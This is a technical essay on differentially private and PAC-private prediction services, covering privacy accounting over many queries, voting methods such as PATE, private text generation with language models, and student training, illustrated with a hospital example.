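An attacker can hold several conversations with a service at once and use an answer from one to choose the next question in another. This doesn't make the privacy loss harder to add up if every answer is a score with its own noise, because the hospital can add each answer's loss to one running total. It is harder when a service keeps a secret random number throughout a conversation, as the sparse vector technique described below does. The usual proof treats each finished conversation as one release and adds up their losses, so it doesn't work when conversations overlap.

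In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan and Tianhao Wang prove that an attacker gains no advantage by overlapping conversations if each conversation has a pure ε. They show that a simulator could play the service's part in a whole conversation after seeing one toss of a biased coin, without knowing the attacker's strategy in advance. The same coin is the worst case for a single answer. So 100 overlapping conversations with an ε of 0.1 each reveal no more than 100 tosses, and their total ε is at most 4.3 at δ = 10^-5.

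Their result for conversations with a δ was weaker. For ten conversations with an ε of 0.1 each, their limit on the total δ was 16 times the δ of one conversation, instead of ten times. They conjectured that the extra loss was an artefact of the proof, and Xin Lyu proved in 2022 that overlapping the conversations doesn't help the attacker in this case either.

Vadhan and Wang also considered cases involving several organisations. If the hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy each run a private service and all hold data about Alice, an attacker can query all three. The theorem gives the total loss, but none of the three can enforce a limit on it unless they share their records of privacy loss.

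### Charging less for an answer

A hundred answers is very few for a service that expects thousands of users. One way to make the privacy budget last longer is to use it only for surprising answers. The hospital could publish a simple model trained on public data and use its private models only to check that model's scores. For each question, it would compare the gap between the public and private scores with a threshold. If the gap is small, the user gets the public score. If it is large, the hospital releases a noisy private score and counts it against the budget.

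The checks use private data too, so they also need noise. In the sparse vector technique, which Dwork and Roth explain in detail, the service adds Laplace noise once to the threshold, keeps the noisy threshold secret, and adds fresh Laplace noise to each gap. The privacy loss from a run of checks doesn't depend on how many gaps turn out to be small. Suppose Alice's record changes every gap by at most Δ. If we raise the secret threshold by Δ, every gap that was below it without her record is still below it with her record, so one change to the threshold's noise accounts for all the small gaps. The first large gap needs another change, of at most 2Δ, to its own noise. With noise of scale 2Δ/ε on the threshold and 4Δ/ε on each gap, each change adds ε/2 to the privacy loss, for a total of ε. After a large gap, the service has to add fresh noise to the threshold, and the next run adds another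 ε of privacy loss.

At ε = 1, however, each gap gets noise of scale 0.04, so the hospital needs a threshold of about 0.49 to have a 95% chance of no false alarms in 10,000 checks. A threshold that high would miss almost every mistake of the public model. If the hospital had enough patients for 1,000 groups of the same size instead of 100, the error would be ten times smaller and the checks would be useful.

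A service can also keep a separate total of privacy loss for each record. The ordinary rules treat every answer as though it revealed as much as possible about everybody. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, note that typical records contribute little to most answers, and give a filter that increases each record's total according to that record's own influence. *S-BDT* (2023) uses this filter to train decision trees. In each round, the service calculates the privacy loss of every record, leaves out the records whose total would exceed the limit, and computes its answer from the rest. It can continue as long as enough records are still below the limit.

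If Alice's record affected only one in 100 of the hospital's answers, her budget would last for 10,000 answers instead of 100. The hospital has to keep her account secret, because it shows which questions her record affected. The account would also be hard to calculate. To measure how much each patient's record influences a neural network's score, the hospital would have to retrain that patient's model without the record.

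The calculation is much easier for a language model that looks up documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). A document that the service doesn't retrieve has no influence on the reply, so it incurs no privacy loss. MURAG, a method from 2025, uses individual accounting in this way, so each document's loss depends on how often the service retrieves it, not on the total number of questions. The method can answer hundreds of questions at an ε of about 10. It has to select documents by a relevance threshold, because if it took the ten most relevant ones, adding one document could push another off the list, and each document's loss could no longer be counted separately. Popular documents also use up their privacy budgets first, so the service loses the ones that people ask about most.

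A service can also count the privacy loss that actually occurred instead of the worst case. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) does this for services that draft several replies and use a reward model to score them and choose one. Its method aims to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. It adds noise to each draft's score in turn and returns the first draft that passes a random test. Each rejected draft adds a little privacy loss, so a reply that passes on the second attempt causes much less loss than one that passes on the sixteenth. An ordinary filter can't count loss this way, because it requires the service to know the amount before giving the answer.

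Jain and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with up to 16 drafts per question and a total ε of 50. It answered about three times as many questions as it did when they counted all 16 drafts against the privacy budget for every question. But an ε of 50 guarantees almost no privacy, so the experiment shows how many more questions the accounting allows, not that the service protects anyone.

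The last approach is to predict queries, so that the service can answer them as a batch with less noise. *LAPRAS* (Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases that answer counting queries, where many queries are routine reports that recur on a schedule. The system predicts which queries will arrive, answers them at the start with part of the privacy budget, and stores the results. Returning a stored answer when a predicted query arrives uses no more of the budget.

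The rest of the budget has to cover the queries that the system failed to predict, and nobody knows how many there will be. The system estimates this number from how often they turn up. If it expects S queries in total, and the b-th unpredicted one arrives as query number n, the estimate is

S · (b − 1)/(n − 1).

For example, suppose the system expects 1,000 queries, and the fifth unpredicted one is the 41st query. The system then estimates that there will be 100 unpredicted queries in total. That leaves 95 after the current one, so it spends 1/96 of its remaining budget on the current query. This amount depends on the order of the queries, not on the private data. Under basic composition, a service can choose each ε as queries arrive, so a bad prediction makes the answers noisier but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

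On a census dataset with a total ε of 1, the typical error in a count fell from 193 to 14 when almost all the predictions were correct. When almost all were wrong, the error was 202, compared with 187 for adding independent noise to each answer. The method assumes that predicted and unpredicted queries arrive in random order. An attacker could send only predicted queries at first, so that the system underestimates how many unpredicted queries will follow and uses too much of the privacy budget on the first few of them.

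### When the budget runs out

Refusing is the only response that keeps the original promise without further conditions, but the service doesn't have to refuse every query. The hospital can still repeat any answer in its cache, and LAPRAS can still give its stored answers to predicted queries after it stops answering new ones. With individual accounting, the service can keep answering queries without the records that have used up their budgets.

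A service can also avoid running out of privacy budget by spending it all at once. Bhusal and colleagues use a language model to write artificial examples that resemble the private ones, with a total privacy loss fixed in advance. The service puts only the artificial examples into its prompts, so it can answer any number of questions from them without further loss, by the post-processing property of differential privacy. Private training has the same advantage.

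Retraining the model doesn't reset the privacy budget. If the hospital trains a new model on the same patients and releases another 100 answers, Alice's μ rises from 1 to 1.41, the same as if the old model had given 200 answers. After five yearly models with 100 answers each, an attacker could guess correctly 87% of the time. The hospital can start a new count only for people whose records it hasn't used before. If it trains the new model entirely on new patients, Alice's privacy loss doesn't increase.

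Some services reset the count after a fixed period. If the hospital allowed 100 answers a day, its claim of a μ of 1 per day would be true. But an attacker who kept all the answers could guess correctly 91% of the time after a week and 99.7% after 30 days.

Apple's first use of differential privacy shows how resetting a daily limit can hide a growing total. From 2016, its computers added noise to data such as which emojis people used before sending it to the company. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the software by running it and analysing its code. Each item sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 per day across the four features Apple had announced, which could reach 480 in a month under basic composition. The actual loss would be lower for anyone who sent fewer reports than the maximum. The study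 recommended that Apple publish its settings, give users a choice, and set sensible limits for each day and for the lifetime of a device.

Apple has since published some of these settings. Its overview of the system lists an ε of 4 for each emoji report, with up to one report a day, and an ε of 8 for each report on typing suggestions, with up to two a day. These limits are also daily, so the total privacy loss keeps growing as long as a person sends reports.

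## How many answers can a private service give before the noise ruins them?

At a total μ of 1, the hospital can release 100 scores with noise of 0.1, but 10,000 scores need noise as wide as the score scale. A service that releases a label instead of a score can answer more queries, because even a lot of noise often leaves the label unchanged.

### Letting the models vote

*Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formally defines private prediction services. A prediction interface holds a dataset, receives inputs one at a time and returns a prediction for each. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the full record of questions and answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the dataset, however the user chooses the questions.

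One reason to protect answers instead of models is that some simple rules take many training examples to publish privately. Take the rule "yes if the patient's temperature is at least a", where a is unknown and the thermometer has N possible readings. With δ = 0, the number of examples a private algorithm needs to publish its rule grows with log N. Dwork and Feldman found an algorithm that answers a single question privately with a number of examples that doesn't depend on N. It starts with an even chance of answering "yes" and goes through the examples with temperatures lower than the patient's. Each "yes" among them raises the chance by a factor of about e^ε and each "no" lowers it, within fixed limits.

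For other problems, Dwork and Feldman analyse a general method called subsample-and-aggregate, which the hospital already uses when it averages 100 models trained on separate groups of patients. If the models vote for a label instead, one record can change only one vote. Suppose each model is wrong on at most a share α of inputs. Then more than a quarter of the models are wrong on at most a share 4α of inputs, and on the rest the correct label gets at least three quarters of the votes. A number of models proportional to ln(1/α)/ε is enough to find that label privately. For a single answer, Dwork and Feldman prove that no general method can work with much less data. The method needs far more data when even the best available rule makes mistakes, because the models then disagree more often.

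Voting lets the hospital answer more questions for the same total privacy loss. Suppose it counts the "yes" votes among its 100 models, adds Gaussian noise and announces only whether the result is above 50. One record changes the count by at most 1, so giving k answers at a total μ of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of √k votes. If all the models agree, the noise has to exceed 50 votes to reverse the answer, and the hospital can answer about 920 such questions before the noise reverses 5% of them. If the models split 70 to 30, it can answer only about 150.

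PATE, the voting method that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, works the same way with any number of labels. A later version declines to answer when no label is clearly ahead, and counts less privacy loss for answers on which the models agree. If all 100 of the hospital's models vote "yes" and the noise is 10 votes, the announced answer is "no" about three times in ten million. If one model changes its vote, that rises to about five times in ten million, a difference that almost no user could detect. The usual accounting still counts the full privacy loss, a μ of 0.1. But a total that depends on how the models voted is itself private information, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this dependence makes it hard to predict how many answers the service can give.

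### When private training overtakes the vote

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020) was the first experimental comparison of private prediction with private training. The noise in each private-prediction method had to be set for a number of answers, B, fixed in advance. The experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used linear classifiers and repeated every setting 100 times.

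The vote used 256 models and chose each digit with a probability proportional to e^(β × votes), where β = ε/B and B is the number of answers. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, it did better than the other methods for a few dozen answers, but private training overtook it after about 80. The vote becomes less accurate as B grows because β shrinks. If all 256 models vote for the correct digit, the service almost always returns that digit when B = 10, but only 73% of the time when B = 80. When B = 1,000, it does so 13% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

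That setting also understates the privacy loss. When one model switches its vote, one digit loses a vote and another gains one, which can change a digit's probability by a factor of up to e^(2β). The 80 answers together therefore have an ε of up to 2. With the correct β of ε/(2B), private training would overtake the vote after about 40 answers.

With δ = 10^-5, two private-training methods did at least as well as the vote at every budget. One adds noise to the gradients, and the other, loss perturbation, adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises.

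The worst method overall adds noise to the logits of a single model, and it is the one most like the hospital's. The noise can be calibrated only because linear models have a known sensitivity. If training penalises large weights with strength λ, one of N records can move the logits by at most 2√2/(Nλ). With 60,000 images and λ = 0.01, that limit is only about 0.005. But giving 100 answers at a total ε = 1 and δ = 0 requires a noise vector with an average length of 4.7 across the ten logits. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but also pushes the logits closer together, so smaller errors can change the answer.

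The gap was wider for neural networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, private training overtook a vote of 16 networks after about five answers. Even at ε = 5, the best private result was at least 30% below the 86.6% accuracy of a non-private network.

van der Maaten concluded that voting suits small training sets and tens or hundreds of answers, and suggested that better accounting might change this. Private training has also improved since. Zhu and colleagues cite 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network trained from scratch, and 94.7% for one that starts from public images.

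### Why private training has no query count

By the post-processing property, all the answers of a privately trained model together can't reveal more about Alice than its weights would.

A linear model shows how quickly the answers can reveal that much. Suppose Alice's record shifts the weights by a vector v, and the service adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each weight. Someone who saw the weights would have a μ of |v|/s. The answer to an input x shifts by x·v and carries noise of standard deviation s|x|, so its μ is

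|x·v| / (s|x|),

which is never more than |v|/s and equals it when x points in the direction of v. One well-chosen question can therefore reveal as much about Alice as the published weights, and further questions add nothing. Clément Pierquin and colleagues proved results of this kind for linear regression in 2025. They also showed that a limited number of answers to random inputs reveals less than the weights. With 1,000 weights, one random input typically has a μ about 30 times smaller than the weights do.

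So keeping a privately trained model behind an interface gives no extra guarantee against someone who can choose the questions.

### Language models and the cost of each token

The case for private prediction is stronger for large language models, because adding noise to billions of weights during training is slow and many companies can't retrain the models they use, but each token a model generates is a separate answer that adds to the privacy loss.

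PMixED, a method from 2024, splits the private text into parts and fine-tunes a copy of the model on each. For each token, it moves every copy's probabilities close enough to those of a public model, averages them and samples a token from the result. It needs no added noise because the random sampling already hides small differences. But the privacy loss allowed for each token shrinks as the number of tokens grows, and with 100,000 tokens the private copies contribute nothing.

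*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduced AdaPMixED to get past this limit. AdaPMixED first compares a noisy blend of the private models with the public model, and uses the public model alone if the two are very different. For the remaining tokens, it removes each private model in turn, calculates how much the output probabilities change, and counts the largest change as the privacy loss. This loss is usually far below the worst case.

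The table compares AdaPMixED with private training at ε = 8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. All rows use δ = 10^-5.

| Dataset | Tokens | Perplexity, private training | Perplexity, AdaPMixED | ε, AdaPMixED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (encyclopedia articles) | 99,840 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 5.25 |
| One Billion Word (news) | 99,840 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 3.19 |
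| PubMed (medical papers) | 19,968 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 2.86 |
| Air Dialogue (flight bookings) | 16,384 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 6.91 |

Most of the gain came from the new accounting, which calculates the actual change in the probabilities. In a test with 9,728 tokens, this cut ε from 4.4 to 0.96, and the comparison with the public model cut it slightly further, to 0.92.

The two values of ε don't mean the same thing, though. Private training guarantees ε = 8 for any dataset and any number of questions. The 5.25 applies to one dataset and one sequence of tokens, and can be calculated only afterwards. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that publishing this number, or checking it against a preset limit, would leak information. AdaPMixED therefore doesn't meet the definition from Dwork and Feldman. An ordinary privacy filter avoids the problem because it adds up amounts that don't depend on the records. The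 99,840 tokens also amount to only about 500 replies of 200 tokens each.

Google researchers used private prediction for a task with a natural end, writing an artificial dataset. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, choose each token much as Bhusal and colleagues do, from the averaged scores of about 250 prompts. Each prompt asks for text similar to one private example. The researchers got good text with scores limited to between −10 and 10 and a temperature of 2. At these settings, each token adds a ρ of

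½ · (10 / (250 × 2))² = 0.0002.

One batch can produce about 87 tokens at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6. Each private example belongs to only one batch, so the privacy losses of different batches don't add up. A collection of 560,000 reviews makes 2,240 batches, each of which can produce about 87 tokens.

Generating a token adds much less privacy loss if the token is predictable without the private data. The method uses the sparse vector technique to compare the private predictions with those from a public prompt, and takes the public token if they are close. This helps most with rigid formats, where as few as 20% of the tokens need the private data. When the researchers generated film records in JSON, a format for structured data, at ε = 1, public tokens raised the output from 94 records to 893 and the share in valid JSON from 81% to 96%.

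Earlier methods of this type had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels, while Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, enough to train a text classifier. Those classifiers were still less accurate than ones trained on text from the best privately fine-tuned models, but private prediction did better when there was little data. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) reports that, with about 1,000 news articles, a model reached 80.1% accuracy when prompted with examples from private prediction and 68.1% with examples from private fine-tuning. It also reports that private prediction produces its first examples within minutes instead of hours.

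### A million answers with PAC privacy

Zhu and colleagues report a service that gives a million answers while limiting membership guesses to 51.08%. It relies on a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced in 2023. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, while PAC privacy assumes that the training set came from a known random process. Zhu and colleagues start with a pool of records, form 128 random subsets so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset. They then pick one subset at random and answer all questions with its model. The attacker may know the pool, the subsets and all 128 models, but not which subset was picked. Before asking any questions, the attacker has exactly a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether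 Alice's record is in the chosen subset.

The service limits the mutual information between the chosen subset and the answers, which is the average amount by which the answers reduce the attacker's uncertainty about the subset. For a single number, the calculation is short. If the answer has variance v across the 128 models and the service adds Gaussian noise of variance w, the mutual information is at most v/(2w). To keep it below a budget b, the service needs

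w = v/(2b).

The noise depends on how much the models disagree, which the service can measure by running them all. The service doesn't need to know the worst-case sensitivity, so the models can be of any kind.

With a b of 2^-32, scores would be useless. If the models' scores for a patient had a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 460. Zhu and colleagues therefore release only labels. When all 128 models choose the same label, the variance is zero and the service adds no noise. When 127 models choose one label and one model chooses another, the noise is thousands of times larger than the difference between the two labels, and the answer is practically a coin flip. So at this budget, whenever the models disagree, the service guesses among the labels that at least one model chose.

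This explains a surprising pattern in the table, which lists the highest accuracy the theory allows for membership guesses and the service's own accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without noise, the service is 95.8% accurate.

| Budget per answer | Guess limit, 100 answers | Guess limit, 10,000 answers | Guess limit, 1,000,000 answers | Accuracy of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-8 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
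| 2^-16 | 52.8% | 76.9% | 100% | 87.9% |
| 2^-24 | 50.2% | 51.7% | 67.1% | 87.8% |
| 2^-32 | 50.01% | 50.1% | 51.08% | 87.8% |

Accuracy stops falling at about 2^-16 because the answers to disputed questions are already close to random. A smaller budget costs almost nothing more.

### Adding up the information

Privacy loss is harder to add up when the user chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the first answers have narrowed 128 equally likely subsets down to two, and the user now asks a question that one of the two remaining models answers differently from the other 127. The variance of the answers is tiny across all 128 models but about 32 times larger across the remaining two, so noise based on the original 128 subsets would be far too small.

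Zhu and colleagues' service therefore tracks what an ideal attacker would believe. After each answer, it updates the probability of every subset by Bayes' rule and uses these probabilities to calculate the variance for the next question. The total information in a series of answers is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it (the chain rule of information theory). Each answer adds at most b, so T answers reveal at most bT.

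We can check the headline figure from this rule. A million answers at 2^-32 each give a total of 10^6 × 2.33 × 10^-10, or about 2.33 × 10^-4. If an attacker's success rate is 50% plus a, the guarantee requires the total to be at least about 2a² when a is small. So

a ≤ √(2.33 × 10^-4 / 2) = 0.0108,

which gives 51.08%. The information grows in proportion to the number of answers, but the attacker's advantage grows only with its square root, as it does with Gaussian noise under differential privacy. At this rate, the limit would reach the hospital's 69% after about 320 million answers.

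Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew all 128 models and interpreted the answers optimally. At 2^-32, the attacker was right 50% of the time after a million questions. At 2^-16, it was right 65% of the time, against a limit of 100%. The questions were random images from the pool, so better-chosen questions might reveal more.

### What the guarantee assumes

The 51.08% guarantee matches that of differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10^-5, but only against an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Differential privacy still protects Alice if the attacker knows every other record in the training set. Under PAC privacy, an attacker who knows the 128 subsets and finds out whether about ten other patients are in the chosen one can usually tell which subset it is, and so whether Alice is in it, without asking the service any questions. PAC privacy relies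 on the attacker not knowing which subset was chosen, so the hospital would have to choose it at random and keep the choice secret.

The guarantee is also an average over the 128 possible choices and over the noise, so it doesn't promise the same limit for each particular subset. Each model trains on only half of the pool, which reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, halving the data lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 77.8%, and the noise lowered it further to 56.1%.

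Zhu and colleagues compared their service with a differentially private vote that had the same limit on how accurately an attacker can guess membership. As the number of answers grew, the vote's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, while their service's did not. The comparison is fair for that limit, but the vote also protects against attackers that PAC privacy does not cover.

### A million tokens

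Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (September 2026) extended the method to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 on overlapping halves of about 2,000 encyclopedia articles. For each token, a public model lists 200 candidates and each version votes for one. The service adds noise based on how much the versions disagree, then releases the winner, which becomes part of the input for the next token. The privacy accounting still works because each new query depends only on tokens whose privacy loss the service has already counted.

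Text generation normally picks tokens at random, which would make the versions disagree even if they had identical probabilities. The service therefore uses the same random numbers for all of them. Text generated this way was about as varied as human text.

When each of the 128 versions voted for its most likely token, all of them agreed 83% of the time. At a budget of 2^-32 per token, next-token accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model trained on all the articles without protection. After a million tokens, membership guesses can again be right at most 51.08% of the time, but a million tokens is only 5,000 replies of 200 tokens each. Running 128 versions took five times as long as running one.

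The actual leakage was about 17% of the amount the service counted, probably because the service adds the same amount for every token, even though tokens on which all versions agree reveal nothing.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED at the same 73% limit on membership guesses. Their method kept 98% of the accuracy gain its models offered without noise, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and at most 3% at a million. Their version of PMixED used at most 32 private models, while its inventors used 80, and more models might have improved its results.

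The researchers also tested planted text. The versions didn't memorise it on their own, so the researchers forced every version that had seen it to vote for the text's next token. Without noise, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the chosen version had seen the text. At a budget of 2^-16, the attacker learned nothing measurable, but the planted token still appeared about half the time, whether or not the chosen version had seen the text.

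The 64 versions whose data included the text voted for its token and the other 64 didn't, so the noise made the choice a coin flip. If the planted text were a line from Alice's medical record, the service could print it even when her record wasn't in the chosen subset. PAC privacy compares the chosen subset with the other 127, and half of them contain her record. Differential privacy compares the service with one that never had her record, and a small total ε would make the line almost as unlikely to appear as it would be from that service.

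### Training a student on private answers

A service can also stop privacy loss from growing with each query by training a new model on a fixed number of private answers. PATE was originally designed for this. Its voting models, called teachers, label public examples, and the new model, called the student, learns only from these, so the service can even publish the student's weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 210,000 public images, which the CIFAR-10 service labelled at a budget of 2^-32 each. The images came from a different source, and only 59% of the labels were correct. To remove incorrect labels, the service used the size of its noise to test whether another label could have produced the same noisy result, and kept a label only if this was unlikely. At this budget, the test mostly keeps images on which the models agree. It kept 40% of the labels, and over 95% of those were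 correct.

The student reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the 87.8% of the service that taught it. After the service's 210,000 answers, an attacker can guess whether an example was in its training data with at most 50.49% accuracy, and this limit holds however often people use the student. With only 5,000 public images, the student's accuracy was 64%.

An outsider trying to copy the service can do much the same with only the labels, by asking about each image several times and keeping the images whose label never changes. This works because the label varies only where the service's models disagree.

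The hospital would find a student model harder to train, because it would need realistic patient descriptions that aren't themselves private, and its privacy budget allows at most about 920 labels.

### Answering forever

A service could learn from the questions its users send instead of from public examples. In 2023, Moni Naor and colleagues introduced private everlasting prediction, in which a service answers an unlimited stream of questions under a fixed total privacy guarantee. They showed that such a service must use the questions to keep changing its prediction rule. Users' questions can be as sensitive as the training records, especially in a hospital, so the researchers' definition of privacy protects both.

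In each round of the construction, the service trains many models on separate parts of its data, answers questions by a private vote, and then uses the questions and their labels as training data for the next round. The original records are therefore used only in the first round.

The method works for any family of rules that can be learned without privacy from a limited number of examples. The initial dataset has to grow roughly with the square of the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its rules can fit. A fixed number of examples is enough for temperature thresholds even if the thermometer has infinitely many possible readings, although no differentially private algorithm could publish an accurate threshold in that case.

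The theorem covers yes/no questions, and its accuracy guarantee requires the questions to come from the same population as the training data. The privacy guarantee holds without this condition, even when an attacker chooses the questions. But if many users ask about unusual patients, the service will train its next models on those questions, and its answers to everyone may get worse.
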